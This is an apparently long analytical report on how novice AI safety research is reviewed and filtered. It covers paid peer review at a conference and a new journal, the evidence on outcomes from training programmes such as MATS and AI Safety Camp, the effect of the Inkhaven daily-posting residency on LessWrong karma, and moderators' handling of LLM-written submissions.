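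The organisers of the 2025 conference, ODYSSEY, offered to pay reviewers and asked one reviewer of each accepted paper to write a "reviewer abstract", a short public guide to the paper's strengths, weaknesses and likely audience. One reviewer described a result about neural networks as a fairly straightforward extension of known theory, but useful. Another warned readers hoping for new mathematics that they might find the proofs anticlimactic. A busy reader learns much more from these abstracts than from a karma score. The organisers had very little trouble getting authors and reviewers to agree on the wording.

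The managers of the Alignment Journal, which grew out of this project, proposed higher rates in *An alignment journal*.

| | ODYSSEY, 2025 | Journal's initial proposal, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Useful or standard review | $200 | $100 plus $20 a page |
| Excellent review | $400 | Double the standard rate |
| Early delivery | No bonus | $100 for each week before a four-week deadline |
| Reviewer abstract | $100 | $300 |
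| Reviewing cost per paper | About $850 | About $3,000 |

ODYSSEY's reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to reply to authors afterwards. The prompt reports are weak evidence that payment works, because the conference deadline could also explain them, and the organisers hadn't yet paid anyone or surveyed the reviewers when they described the results.

Experience elsewhere suggests that money does attract reviewers. Times Higher Education's *Can journals that pay peer reviewers succeed?* describes a new journal that pays $100 a review. More than 500 reviewers registered without any paid advertising, and the journal had more trouble persuading authors to risk publishing somewhere without an established reputation. But registering is easy, and few people can judge a paper on alignment theory.

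At ODYSSEY's rate, reviewing 100 write-ups a month would cost about $1 million a year, which the field could afford. But with two or three reviewers per write-up, it would also take about 3,000 reviews a year, or 30 from each of 100 experienced people.

The Alignment Journal is intended to operate on a smaller scale. It began with eight senior editors and philanthropic funding, and it covers mainly theoretical and conceptual work. A submission should make a claim that would still matter if any particular model or dataset disappeared. The editors expect to reject benchmark papers without review, as well as interpretability papers that report findings from a model but make no formal claim about what such findings can establish. This rules out much of what beginners write. The editors do want refutations of published results, but the journal's first announcement included no plans for replications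 of experiments, which are among the more useful things a novice can do.

The narrow scope makes sense for a new journal with few editors, and it should protect reviewers' time. It also means that most novice work will still be reviewed in forum comments. The managers have promised to publish turnaround times and reviewer load. The journal invited its first submissions only in 2026, so it is too early to tell whether payment will keep reviewers willing after the novelty wears off.

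The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research in economics and policy, has a model better suited to forum posts because it can evaluate work that is already online. In April 2026 the group asked whether it should take on more technical AI safety research (*Team Discussion*, 2026). It also asked whether it should still evaluate a post by Toby Ord about the limits of reinforcement learning, a method of training AI systems by reward. The post was already six months old, and a themed week on the EA Forum had drawn attention to it in February.

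## Training programmes and what is known of their results

Training programmes influence novice research before any moderator or reviewer sees it. They decide who gets a mentor and a project, and most expect a write-up at the end. Weronika Żurek, who reviewed the field's talent shortages, estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would graduate from research programmes in 2026. One forum post from each would amount to more than half of LessWrong's average yearly total from 2017 to 2024. Funders have put at least $70 million into these programmes, but the results the programmes publish mostly measure careers and provide very little evidence about the quality of the writing.

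### The main programmes

MATS is among the most selective programmes. According to MATS (2026), about 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 cohort and about 120 got offers, or one in 18. In summer 2022, the first round with open applications, the rate was one in three. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, explained in the comments on his post *AI safety undervalues founders* that SPAR can take more people because it is remote and part-time and pays no stipend. AI Safety Camp started in 2018 and puts applicants into teams. Its organisers gave the size of the 2024 camp in their fundraising appeal, *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*.

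| Programme | Size | Time | Work produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | About 120 a cohort (2026) | 10 weeks in 2024, with an optional extension | A research project with a mentor |
| SPAR | About 300 a batch (2025) | Part-time | A research project with a mentor |
| AI Safety Camp | 130 people on 26 projects (2024) | Roughly 100 hours (2022) | A team project, presented at the end and written up |
| ARENA | About 30 a cohort | A few weeks | Mainly coding exercises |

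Other programmes range from a weekend to several months. Apart Research holds weekend sprints in which teams write a short report. BlueDot Impact offers introductory courses. Dovetail, a small group led by Alex Altair, runs a fellowship on the mathematics of agents. The Anthropic Fellows programme pays outsiders to do research with the company's staff. Pivotal runs for nine weeks in London, and most of its fellows complete a paper or report of 10 to 20 pages, according to its *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*. Many programmes accept people who have neither a doctorate nor earlier machine learning papers, according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026).

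Adding up the programmes' participant numbers overstates how many people they train. One newcomer went through 647 alumni profiles from nine of the more advanced fellowships and found that 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship. The profiles came from LinkedIn and covered perhaps a third to a half of all alumni, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

### What the projects are about

Pranjal Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2026) labels the publicly listed projects and mentor streams of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp with their research themes. Garg, who had been applying to such programmes mostly without success, treats each project as a bet by senior people on what the next researchers should learn. His account of the results begins with mechanistic interpretability, the area where academics complain that trainees reinvent old methods.

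Public lists show what mentors offered, which may differ from what participants did. In the 2022 camp, half or more of the teams explored angles their mentors hadn't planned. The camp's 2024 projects ranged from mathematical theories of agents to copyright litigation. According to Kidd, MATS has moved from theory towards experiments.

A MATS mentor at a recent poster session thought that a large majority of the projects were fairly shallow, though he had only skimmed them. He acknowledged that deep work is hard to finish in three months, but he also blamed the incentives. In his view, a fellow's career benefits most from a project that outsiders can quickly recognise as an achievement, even if the mentor wants the fellow to spend the time thinking. He had spent his own internship in 2017 mostly thinking and produced a few blog posts, and he had begun choosing fellows who would be happy to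 do the same. If he is right about the incentives, programmes will produce many small, tidy write-ups even when everyone involved would prefer fewer, deeper ones.

### Interviews at AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp has had more outside scrutiny than most programmes. In 2022 the independent researcher Charlie Steiner interviewed some of its participants and mentors for *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*. He had expected the research itself to account for about 25% of the camp's value, but afterwards put it at 15%. He attributed 35% to letting people test whether they suited alignment research, and 30% to helping them show their skills to employers and collaborators. These are one person's impressions, but the camp's coordinator said they matched his own for the first five camps.

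The participants Steiner met had typically been thinking about alignment for one to three years and had good technical skills but little research experience. They liked their projects, but everyone he asked acknowledged that the camp was short and that they hadn't been as ambitious as possible. Some discovered that alignment research wasn't for them. Steiner counted this as a success, and it is one for them and for the field's funders, but forum readers may still come across the projects they wrote up.

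The mentors mattered less than Steiner had expected. Most had little time, so the teams made the decisions, and the mentors gave occasional advice and proofread the final report. A well-known mentor's name on a camp write-up from those years is therefore weak evidence that an expert had checked the work. The organisers later had mentors propose the research problems. Of six mentors who gave feedback on the first results, three were a little negative and three were somewhat or very positive.

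### Judging the camp's research

The organisers of AI Safety Camp keep a list of about 50 research outputs from past camps. The list came up in January 2024, when the camp was running out of money and supporters and critics were arguing over whether to save it. Thomas Kwa, an alignment researcher, wrote in the comments on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* that he suspected funders might have had a good reason to decline. He checked the papers listed in the camp's fundraising appeal and found that all but two dated from 2021 or earlier. The two later papers appeared in a second-tier journal and a conference workshop.

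One of the organisers replied that the camp trains people on the edge of the field and doesn't aim for prestigious papers. He asked critics to look at the forum posts too and invited Kwa to read some and give his opinion.

Kwa said he had neither the time nor the expertise, because the posts covered so many areas. He did compare one post, on "soft optimization" (designing AI systems that don't push a goal to its extreme), with one of his own. His had taken nine person-weeks, and he considered it not quite good enough to publish or pursue further, though it might develop into a workshop paper. He estimated that the camp's post had taken 24 person-weeks (four people working half-time for 12 weeks) and thought it contained slightly less work of slightly lower quality.

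A member of the team replied that the figure was closer to 12 to 15 person-weeks. Each of them had worked about 10 hours a week and spent much of that time learning the subject. The correction is plausible, since four people working 10 hours a week for 12 weeks comes to 480 hours, or 12 full-time weeks.

Even on the lower figure, the team spent more time than Kwa did and produced a slightly weaker post, as one would expect from part-time beginners. But Kwa knew who had written each piece, one of them was his own, and a single post is poor evidence about 50. The exchange is more useful as evidence about how much attention reviewers give such work. Kwa knew the field well and cared about the quality of the camp's research, but he could comment on only one item. A former participant who defended the camp had looked only briefly at the current projects, which seemed no worse on average than those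 from their own year.

### The external assessment

The camp also commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to assess it. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, Holton and Yagudin (2024) disclosed that Arb's directors had attended the camp and that the camp's organisers could comment on a draft. Holton, who led the work, had no such connection to the camp. The assessors surveyed former participants and separately looked up the careers of 101 people from the fourth to sixth camps. The two methods gave very different estimates of how many people the camp had turned into researchers.

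| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| First publication on AI came after the camp (21 of 101) | 20.8% |
| The same, without earlier research experience in the area (8 of 101) | 7.9% |
| Survey respondents who called the camp pivotal (4 of 24) | 16.7% |
| The same, if the camp converted none of the people who didn't reply (4 of 249) | 1.6% |

Holton's final estimate, held with 70% confidence, was that 5 to 10% of participants become new researchers. If a camp of 100 people costs $60,000 to $300,000, each new researcher would cost $6,000 to $60,000. The organisers quoted the middle of that range, $12,000 to $30,000, in their appeal. By comparison, a year's grant for someone learning alignment research averaged $53,000.

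The estimate depends on judging what people would have done without the camp, and its participants were already interested in the field. Holton had expected nearly all of them to be heading into alignment research anyway and was surprised to find clear exceptions. These exceptions make it more believable that the camp changed some careers, but they don't show how many.

The larger gap for forum readers is that the assessors didn't count a participant's camp project, or work that followed from it, as a publication. This was sensible because they wanted to know who kept doing research, but it leaves out the write-ups that the camp adds to the forums. They also assumed that more alignment research is good, and said they could not measure its quality. At their rate, the 2024 camp would have produced 7 to 13 new researchers along with 26 projects. Whether one new researcher justifies two to four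 novice projects depends on how good the projects are and who has to read them.

### An audit of 17 programmes

Most programmes have published less about their results than the camp has. In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety audited 17 of them, including MATS, SPAR, ARENA, BlueDot, Apart Research and the Anthropic Fellows. She used AI to find what each had published, then checked every figure against the live page.

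| Published evidence | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group or follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats next to the headline figure | 2 |
| Full cost per outcome | 1 |

A job placement percentage is hard to interpret without a response rate. LASR Labs, for example, advertised in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security. BlueDot reported that a quarter of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months, but didn't define an impactful role or explain how it counted them.

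The auditor noticed that the richest organisations often shared the least. Kidd said that AI Safety Camp paid for an outside assessment because it was struggling to raise money, and that better-funded programmes had less reason to do so. He also said that Coefficient Giving, a large funder of the field, had carried out several detailed investigations of MATS but never published them. The programmes may therefore have better evidence than outsiders can see, but outsiders can't check it, and deciding whether to fund a programme is different from measuring its effects.

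The audit quickly prompted ML4Good, a training programme that wasn't among the 17, to publish an assessment it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment included a response rate and a full cost per outcome. It had no comparison group, but ML4Good said it would aim to add one for its next cohort.

### MATS's survey and the problem of selection

MATS was one of the more open programmes in the audit. It surveyed its alumni, and 46% replied. Of those who replied, 78% thought it "possibly" or "probably" true that they would not have published without MATS. In the survey, 10% of alumni said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said it had done so by one to six months.

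These answers are respondents' guesses about what would have happened without the programme. The 78% also combines "possibly" with the much stronger "probably". If that figure covers everyone who replied, the share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of those who didn't reply would agree, to 90%, if all of them would.

The auditor's main objection was about selection. MATS picks very motivated people, and 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Such people might well have found another way into alignment research, in which case some of the programme's apparent effect comes from whom it selects.

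Kidd replied that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into the field as fast as possible, even if they would have entered it anyway. Presumably, anyone who could have gone straight into a better job would have done so. This is a fair argument that MATS offers fellows something they couldn't easily get elsewhere, but it doesn't show how much time they save. He also quoted Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of Apollo Research, who said that it would not exist without MATS. Hobbhahn is in a good position to know how Apollo began, although MATS naturally quotes the alumni whose stories reflect best on it.

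When a programme's graduate gets a job, someone equally good might otherwise have filled the post. The auditor found no programme that had published evidence on this. Programmes could ask employers who their next choice was. One commenter pointed out that a fellowship may also save an employer a lot of screening time, even if the employer would have hired the same person anyway.

Even if MATS caused 78% of those publications, the survey doesn't measure how good they are, which is a more basic question for forum readers.

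### The proposed near-miss study

The auditor proposed a near-miss comparison of applicants just above an admission cutoff with those just below it. The two groups should be almost equally able at the start, so the programme would probably be the cause of a large gap between them later. Her main outcome was whether someone works full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, and her second was publications. Researchers could find both online, and programmes already have the application scores. The study would need no survey and no change to admissions, but programmes would need applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their data.

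The design works only if selectors can't reliably tell the two groups apart, and the evidence suggests they can't. The forum user LawrenceC collected a senior researcher's ratings of how promising 60 junior researchers had seemed at first and how they looked later. The average rating changed by only 0.05 on a ten-point scale, but the standard deviation of the changes was 1.37, so many individual ratings moved by a point or more. The two strongest performers had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". These were one person's ratings, and hindsight may have affected the rater's memory of the first impressions.

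Data from MATS are consistent with this. In three cohorts, information from applications explained about 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* concludes that fine distinctions within the top fifth are largely guesswork. Mentors rated only the people who got in, so applications may be better at separating strong from weak candidates across the whole pool.

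Small cohorts seriously limit what a comparison of admitted applicants and near-misses can show. In an invented example, 75% of 60 admitted people end up working in the field, compared with 60% of 60 near-misses. The estimated effect is 15 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 32, so the study couldn't rule out no effect. With 240 people in each group, the interval would be about 7 to 23. Programmes would probably have to pool their data to reach that size, and would then learn less about any one of them.

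Many applicants who are narrowly rejected train elsewhere or apply again. According to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before. A study comparing narrowly rejected applicants with participants would therefore compare a place on the programme with whatever rejected applicants do next, which may be another fellowship. This comparison would help decide whether to expand one programme, but it could make training as a whole look less effective than it is.

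Someone from ML4Good also objected that the course exists mostly for its best three participants, who may have more impact than the other twelve combined, and that a near-miss study would never include them. The auditor answered that those people are also the most likely to succeed without the course. Neither has data on this. But people near the cutoff are the right ones to study when deciding whether a programme should grow, because a larger cohort would admit more people like them.

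Other commenters suggested drawing lots among the best applicants, which would give stronger evidence. Kidd objected that mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, that results take 6 to 18 months, and that AI is moving too fast to risk weakening a cohort. The auditor replied that her version would not affect any cohort, because it would use past decisions. MATS has no single cutoff, since mentors rank their own applicants. But it put about 63 people on its waiting list in summer 2026, and they would be a natural group to follow.

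The same study could also cover the quality of research if experienced readers judged write-ups by both groups without knowing who had written them. Judging 30 write-ups from each group, at 20 minutes apiece, would take each reader only 20 hours.

### Papers and citations

MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* has the best public data on output, covering fellows from late 2023 to early 2026. Cohort numbers ending in .1 refer to extensions, and people who took part more than once appear only under their latest cohort.

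| Latest cohort | Fellows | With at least one publication | Median publications | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 26 | 54% | 1 | 41.7 |
| 5.1 | 25 | 76% | 1 | 45.9 |
| 6.0 | 42 | 62% | 1 | 33.0 |
| 6.1 | 33 | 94% | 3 | 37.8 |
| 7.0 | 27 | 70% | 2 | 10.3 |
| 7.1 | 46 | 80% | 2 | 18.9 |
| 8.0 | 21 | 48% | 0 | 0.9 |
| 8.1 | 75 | 63% | 1 | 8.3 |
| 9.0 | 87 | 14% | 0 | 2.2 |

The low figures for recent cohorts don't show a decline, because those fellows have had much less time to publish and collect citations. A typical fellow from the older cohorts has one to three publications, so most add few papers to the field. Fellows who stayed for an extension were more likely to have published. The extra time may have helped, since MATS reports that after the first 10 weeks in 2024, fellows generally felt they had only begun to build momentum and were far from publishable results. Stronger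 fellows may also have been more likely to stay on.

The citation averages are harder to interpret. Some fellows wrote influential papers, so a few people may account for much of each average. For example, the 26 fellows of cohort 5.0 have about 1,080 citations between them. If one fellow had 800 of those, the other 25 would average about 11. MATS doesn't report the median citation count or the number of uncited papers, and the data don't cover forum posts. For AI Safety Camp, Holton and Yagudin counted publications but not citations. They found that 67 of the 101 people they looked up had written something about AI, including LessWrong posts, and 48 had a publication.

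Self-reports could be unreliable here too, but they seem fairly accurate about whether someone has published. In MATS's 2025 alumni survey, 70% of respondents from cohort 7.0 reported a publication, the same share as in the table, and the figures for cohorts 6.0 and 7.1 were also close to the table's. However, the survey had only 10 to 20 respondents from each of these cohorts, and the table includes publications that came out after the survey.

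Direct judgements of quality are rare. PIBBSS, a fellowship that brings in researchers from other disciplines, quoted a mentor who described one of its 2024 results as "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp". The organisers chose that result as a highlight, so typical results were presumably weaker.

Mentors can also be too hopeful. In a retrospective on the winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS reported that mentors thought 77% of the fellows they evaluated could publish a paper at a top conference within a year. About two years later, 65% of the fellows listed under that cohort and its extension had published anything. The two groups of fellows don't match exactly, and "could" is weaker than a forecast, but relying on mentors' expectations instead of reading the papers would be unwise.

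### The shortage of mentors

Trained novices need more supervision than the field can easily provide. In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that a lack of senior people who could supervise others was a major bottleneck. Each senior person can supervise only a few juniors well. Organisations therefore try to hire people who need little help, and rely heavily on recommendations from researchers they trust. This gives novices a strong reason to join a programme even if they could do the research alone.

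If each of Żurek's 2,000 to 2,500 fellows gets one hour a week from a mentor for 10 weeks, the total is 20,000 to 25,000 hours, the equivalent of about 10 to 12 people working full-time for a year. The field can supply these hours, but they come from a small group who could also be reviewing papers or doing their own research. Kidd calls mentors MATS's main client because they volunteer their time, and says the best ones want to work only with the strongest applicants.

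MATS is short of mentors it considers good enough, rather than of people willing to mentor. It was accepting only 27% of applications from would-be mentors, which were growing 2.2-fold a year, faster than those from fellows. AI Safety Camp instead looks for promising project leaders who aren't yet well known, so that it doesn't compete for established mentors. This saves expert time during the camp, but readers and moderators may have to do more of the checking afterwards.

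Some fellows will eventually become mentors themselves, but Kidd estimated that applications from fellows were growing 1.8-fold a year while the number of people working in the field after training grew only 1.25-fold. If both rates continued for three years, the ratio of applicants to people working in the field after training would about triple. Screening would then take more work, even if programmes admitted no more people than before.

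### The dispute over recruitment

Kidd wants the field to grow much faster. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, he attributes some of the resistance to an influential 2022 memo, which argued against "mass movement building" because it would dilute the field's quality. Kidd, who acknowledges his own interest as the founder of an organisation, says he doesn't really understand the concern. He argues that grantmakers and more advanced programmes can keep their standards high, and that forums can change their moderation or the effect of karma if weak posts crowd them. As a last resort, he says, funders could slow growth. He also argues that most smart people still work on other things, so newcomers won't necessarily be worse than the people already in the field. Even if they are, he expects the total amount of good work to rise.

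LessWrong tightened its moderation when newcomers arrived, which supports part of this argument. But the stricter rules also took up moderators' time, and the site lost some good posts as a result. Later screening protects readers only if someone has time to do it well.

A commenter who hires for Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, thought later screening would fail for another reason. People whom the field attracts and then rejects may feel they deserve its money and jobs. This gives them a motive to make themselves look better than they are, which makes references, applications and other signals less reliable. In the worst case, organised groups try to weaken the field's judgement to get in. The commenter compared this to the pressure on elite universities to lower admission standards and inflate grades.

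Kidd answered that he hadn't felt much pressure from rejected applicants, and that the bar at MATS had risen with every round for four years. He cited the falling acceptance rate and better coding scores and mentor ratings. The Lightcone commenter said it was "very very obvious" that the typical fellow had become weaker, and that half couldn't explain by the end of the programme why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd disputed this. Someone who had attended both the fourth and eighth cohorts guessed that quality had fallen slightly, but remembered more very incompetent people in the fourth.

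MATS's own data support neither account of a steady trend. In 2026, MATS found that mentors' average ratings had stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from the sixth cohort to the ninth. The ratings may not reflect real changes, because mentors have different standards and most of their scores reflect a general impression. They could miss a shift towards people who are better at experiments and worse at explaining the risks, which is largely what Kidd and the commenter disagreed about. A lower acceptance rate doesn't show whether participants improved either, since it could reflect more weak applicants.

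Scores on CodeSignal, a standard coding test, predicted who got into MATS but had almost no relationship to how mentors later rated those admitted, which fits the warning about unreliable signals. This may be because applicants learned to prepare for the test, or because most of those admitted had high scores, which left little variation to compare. In its analysis, MATS recommended giving the test less weight.

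There is little direct evidence that rejected applicants turn against the field. About a quarter of the summer 2026 applicants to MATS were reapplying, which means many of the people it rejects still want to join. Some may be learning to impress the selectors, as the commenter fears, while others may have got better at research. Reading what they wrote between applications would help to distinguish the two groups.

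## A month of daily posting on LessWrong, November 2025

Novices have added posts to LessWrong over several years, while the site's rules, its audience and the AI news also changed, so their effect is hard to isolate. In November 2025, the number of posts rose by 57% because writers at a residency called Inkhaven had promised to publish every day. The residency serves as a natural experiment because it sharply changed one thing, the number of posts. The median karma of everyone else's posts fell from 16 to 13.

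### The residency

Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, hosted Inkhaven at its conference venue in California. In *8 Questions for the Future of Inkhaven*, the organiser, Pace (2025), wrote that any of the 41 residents who failed to publish on a given day would have to leave. The announcement, *The Inkhaven Residency*, argues that participants in other fellowships, which had lasted months or years with very little public output, would have contributed more by blogging regularly. The MATS mentor had the opposite complaint, that fellows produce shallow projects when they should be thinking.

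Most of the residents were not novices in the sense used here. According to the announcement, having written a post or two with at least 100 karma was a good sign that a LessWrong user should apply. Of 100 posts from late October 2025, only 11 had that much karma. The residents also wrote about whatever they liked. One of them, who had mostly written about AI and mathematics on LessWrong, said in *Subscribe to my Inkhaven feed* that they planned to spend the month mainly on other things. Inkhaven therefore tests how a large number of quickly written posts affects a forum's readers, and only indirectly how beginners' research affects them.

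Residents didn't have to post on LessWrong, partly because the organisers weren't sure the site was ready for another 30 posts a day. Most published on Substack instead. LessWrong had 272 more posts than in the previous month, less than a quarter of the 1,230 that 41 people posting daily would write in 30 days.

### What happened to the forum

| | October 2025 | November 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
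| Posts | 477 | 749 | +57% |
| Posts per day | 15.4 | 25.0 | +62% |
| Words | 1.0 million | 1.46 million | +45% |
| Words per post | about 2,100 | about 1,950 | −7% |
| Median karma of non-participants' posts | 16 | 13 | −19% |

Twenty-one residents, coaches and visiting writers drove the increase, along with three others who had announced that they would also post daily. If those 24 people account for all of it, they averaged about 11 more posts each than in October. LessWrong staff wrote 21% of the words that participants posted on the site. The average post got only slightly shorter, so the extra posts weren't mostly brief notes.

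The forum's figures give an earlier total of 477 posts without naming the month, but October fits well. GreaterWrong (2025), an alternative website for reading LessWrong, lists 50 posts from 25 to 28 October, or about 15 a day, which matches 477 in a 31-day month. Its list for 12 to 14 November has about 25 a day, which matches 749 in 30 days. An online imitation called Halfhaven had already started in October, and its participants may have raised the baseline a little.

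### Did readers have a fixed number of votes to give?

With fixed reader attention, more posts mean less attention for each. If readers had given out the same total karma in November as in October, spread over 57% more posts, each post would have received about 64% (1/1.57) as much as before, and a typical score would have fallen from 16 to about 10. It actually fell to 13, about half as large a drop.

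Two possible explanations are that readers voted more in total and that they ignored many of the participants' posts, which left more votes for everyone else. A rough calculation suggests the second is unlikely to be enough by itself. Suppose non-participants wrote 477 posts in both months and their total karma fell in line with the median, to 81% of its October level. If the total karma for all posts stayed at October's level, the participants' 272 posts would share the remaining 19%, averaging about a third as much karma per post as October's posts.

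The participants' posts seem to have scored much higher than that. The mid-November list on GreaterWrong includes 12 posts by six people connected with Inkhaven, some of them LessWrong staff. Their median score is about 68, compared with about 18 for the other 38 posts, some of which are also by participants. These six are among the site's best-known writers, so they don't represent all 24, but the others would have had to score very low to bring the average down to a third of October's.

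Average scores are a more direct check because they depend on the total karma that readers gave. The 50 posts from 22 to 24 October and the 50 from 25 to 28 October average 39 points. If readers' attention had stayed fixed, the average would have fallen to about 25 in November. Instead, the 50 mid-November posts average 42, or 35 without the most popular one. These samples are small and cover only a few days each, but they suggest that total voting grew roughly in step with the number of posts, at least in the middle of the month. Some of the new votes may have come from the participants themselves, who had friends' posts to read every day.

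More votes don't necessarily mean more careful reading, since a reader can upvote a post after skimming it. Karma also gives extra weight to established users' votes, so a few enthusiastic regulars could account for much of the growth.

### Why the median is a rough guide

The median is the score of the middle post, so it can stay the same while the total changes a lot. For example, five posts with scores of 4, 9, 16, 60 and 211 total 300 points. If the top two fell to 30 and 91, the total would halve but the median would still be 16. A fall in the median from 16 to 13 therefore doesn't measure how much total attention the non-participants lost.

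The comparison also depends on whose posts it includes. If October's median of 16 covers posts by people who joined Inkhaven a month later, excluding those popular authors in November would lower the median even if everyone else's posts got as many votes as before. The figures also date from 2 December, when every October post had been up for at least a month and some November posts for only a few days. With more time, November's median might have moved closer to October's.

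Scores also vary a lot from day to day. Before Inkhaven began, the median fell from 28 for the posts of 22 to 24 October to about 14 for those of 25 to 28 October. Monthly medians are steadier because they cover hundreds of posts, but given how widely the scores in those two lists vary, chance could still shift the difference between two monthly medians by about five points either way. The three-point drop is therefore compatible with no effect, and 13 isn't clearly different from the 10 expected if attention were fixed. The averages are better evidence against fixed attention, despite the small samples.

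### Easy posts and hard posts

Even a precise measure of karma would not show whether the posts were worth reading. Ruby, a member of the LessWrong team, describes an informal test of this in *Ruby's Inkhaven Retrospective*. He joined the residency hoping to write a serious series on how differences in people's thinking lead them to reason badly. On days when that was too hard, he wrote what he called filler, including posts about motorsport, and the filler did better than the serious posts.

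Ruby's first post, which he wrote on the spur of the moment, suggested asking what is hard about any given activity. It had 73 points on GreaterWrong's mid-November list, while his post the next day, about how detailed thoughts are, had 24. A post about being sad to lose the puzzles reached 114. Ruby had expected that one to be popular, and concluded that "if you write applause lights you get karma" (applause lights are statements that mainly invite agreement).

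The easy posts may have been better written. Ruby had explained motorsport many times before, but he was still working out his ideas about thinking as he published them, and he did almost no editing. He suspected the series would have worked better as a single long post. Another writer suggested in the comments that posts on difficult topics naturally interest fewer people, though some readers had later told this writer that such posts changed their lives. A third writer had found that more effort usually brought more karma on LessWrong, the opposite of Ruby's pattern.

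These are a few authors' impressions of their own work, and authors can overrate the posts they worked hardest on. But the problem matters for alignment research, where useful results are often technical and interest few people. A beginner who uses karma to decide what to write next could learn to avoid such work. Karma also doesn't show whether a claim is true. One Inkhaven resident re-ran a very popular psychology study and couldn't reproduce its result. Such a post is valuable only if the resident did the work properly, which readers can't tell from the score.

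### Fatigue and practice

One reader found the month tiring and was extremely glad when the number of posts fell again. Another considered unsubscribing from several participants because their posts were low quality, and skimmed or ignored some posts while reading others. This reader still approved of intense practice and hoped that the participants' later writing would benefit.

A long-standing user who tried to read at least the title of every LessWrong post had worried about this before the residency began. The user also thought that relying on karma to cut the volume would make it harder for new people who belonged on the site to become part of it.

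These comments come from people who cared enough to write, so they don't show how common fatigue was. They are compatible with the rise in voting, since some readers may have welcomed the extra posts while others gave up on them. A resident who read 70% of the first ten days' submissions found the median quality much higher than expected, but thought some posts had taken little effort and offered little insight.

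The participants mostly valued the practice. In *A Statistical Analysis of Inkhaven*, 36 of them rated the format of 30 posts in 30 days 6.4 out of 10 on average, with a median of 7. When asked for the best thing about the month, 19 mentioned writing, often the deadline or how much they had finished. But one had published "a lot of garbage filler" to meet the deadline, and another had left most of their more sensitive posts unpublished because there wasn't time to be careful with them. The survey measured how people felt at the end of an intense month, and nobody compared their writing with that of similar people who hadn't attended.

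Inkhaven also had an unusually good supply of reviewers, with five full-time coaches and many visiting writers. On the second day, Pace put residents in feedback groups of five, but about half didn't go. Residents could sign up for a group every day after that, but on most days no group met. Several later wished the organisers had pushed them harder to get feedback. Authors with a post due by midnight had little time to use the available help, so a shortage of experienced people was not the main obstacle. Training programmes that want better write-ups may need to leave time between the first draft and publication, as well as find more mentors.

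### Later months and later rounds

Competition from the extra posts doesn't seem to have lowered the scores of November's best posts. The month's 50th-highest score on GreaterWrong was 114, compared with 92 in December, after the residency had ended. More posts would normally raise the 50th-highest score, so this doesn't show that quality improved. Habryka, LessWrong's head, wrote eight of November's top 50 posts, and the result might have been different without them.

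The second round, in April 2026, was larger. According to Slime Mold Time Mold's *Links for April 2026* (2026), about 55 residents wrote more than 1,500 posts and 800,000 words, with a minimum of 500 words a post, and only one person missed a deadline. These totals cover posts on any website, so they don't show how many appeared on LessWrong or how other authors' karma changed. The second group may have affected LessWrong less. In Signore Galilei's *Going Back* (2026), a returning resident calls the group "a bit less rationalist" than the first and complains of too many posts about Inkhaven itself.

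Of the 50 highest-scoring posts of 2026 up to late May on GreaterWrong (2026), 17 are from April and 12 are from February, the next highest month. This is consistent with April being a busy month in which readers voted more. It is weak evidence for any effect of Inkhaven, because several of the top April posts are by prominent authors who might have written them anyway, and because the list leaves out typical posts, which crowding would harm most.

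A third round, for about 40 people, is running from 10 November to 11 December 2026. In *Inkhaven 3*, the organiser, Prasad (2026), rejects the charge that much of the earlier writing was "abject slop" and points to many posts he thinks are excellent. He attended both earlier rounds and was recruiting for the third, so he had reason to emphasise the successes. A list of good posts also can't show what the average post was like. He still wants better and more ambitious writing, and plans to select residents more strictly and hold more workshops.

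The test could be repeated with better data from the new round. Because the round covers parts of two calendar months, the comparison should use daily counts from before, during and after the residency, and measure each post's karma after the same number of days. Counting first-time authors' AI posts separately would address the question about novices more directly, because the overall median might barely change if those posts lost readers while established authors kept theirs.

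## Machine-written submissions to LessWrong and the EA Forum, 2025 to 2026

The Inkhaven writers spent a month publishing one post a day. By 2025, anyone could have an LLM write a post of the same length in a minute or two, with headings, caveats and a description of experiments that nobody had run. LessWrong responded by keeping most of this text out, while the EA Forum labels it and mostly leaves readers to judge it.

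### What the moderators receive

Several figures appear in comments on LessWrong, and they count different things. Moderators gave all but the last, which a user who opposed the labelling rules took from the site's public list of posts.

| Figure | What it counts | When |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5 a day | Submitted posts that an LLM wrote | Spring 2025 |
| About 8 a day, once below 1 | Rejected posts | Mid-2025 |
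| About 30 a day | New users to process, more than half of them rejected | Mid-2025 |
| About 12 a day | Submitted posts that an LLM obviously wrote | 2025 or 2026 |
| 507 a month | Accepted posts | February 2026 |

The two mid-2025 figures don't quite agree. One moderator's estimate of more than half of 30 users implies over 15 rejections a day, but the team counted 8 posts a day and about 80 comments a month, or roughly 11 rejections a day in total. The moderator suspected that the team sometimes put off reviewing the queue, which made it look longer on the days they did. The count is more reliable, and it still shows at least an eightfold rise.

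The moderators spent 5 to 15 minutes a day on the dozen daily machine-written posts, or 25 to 75 seconds per post. That adds up to 30 to 90 hours a year. The total is this low only because nobody reads the posts properly. Spending 20 minutes on each would take four hours a day.

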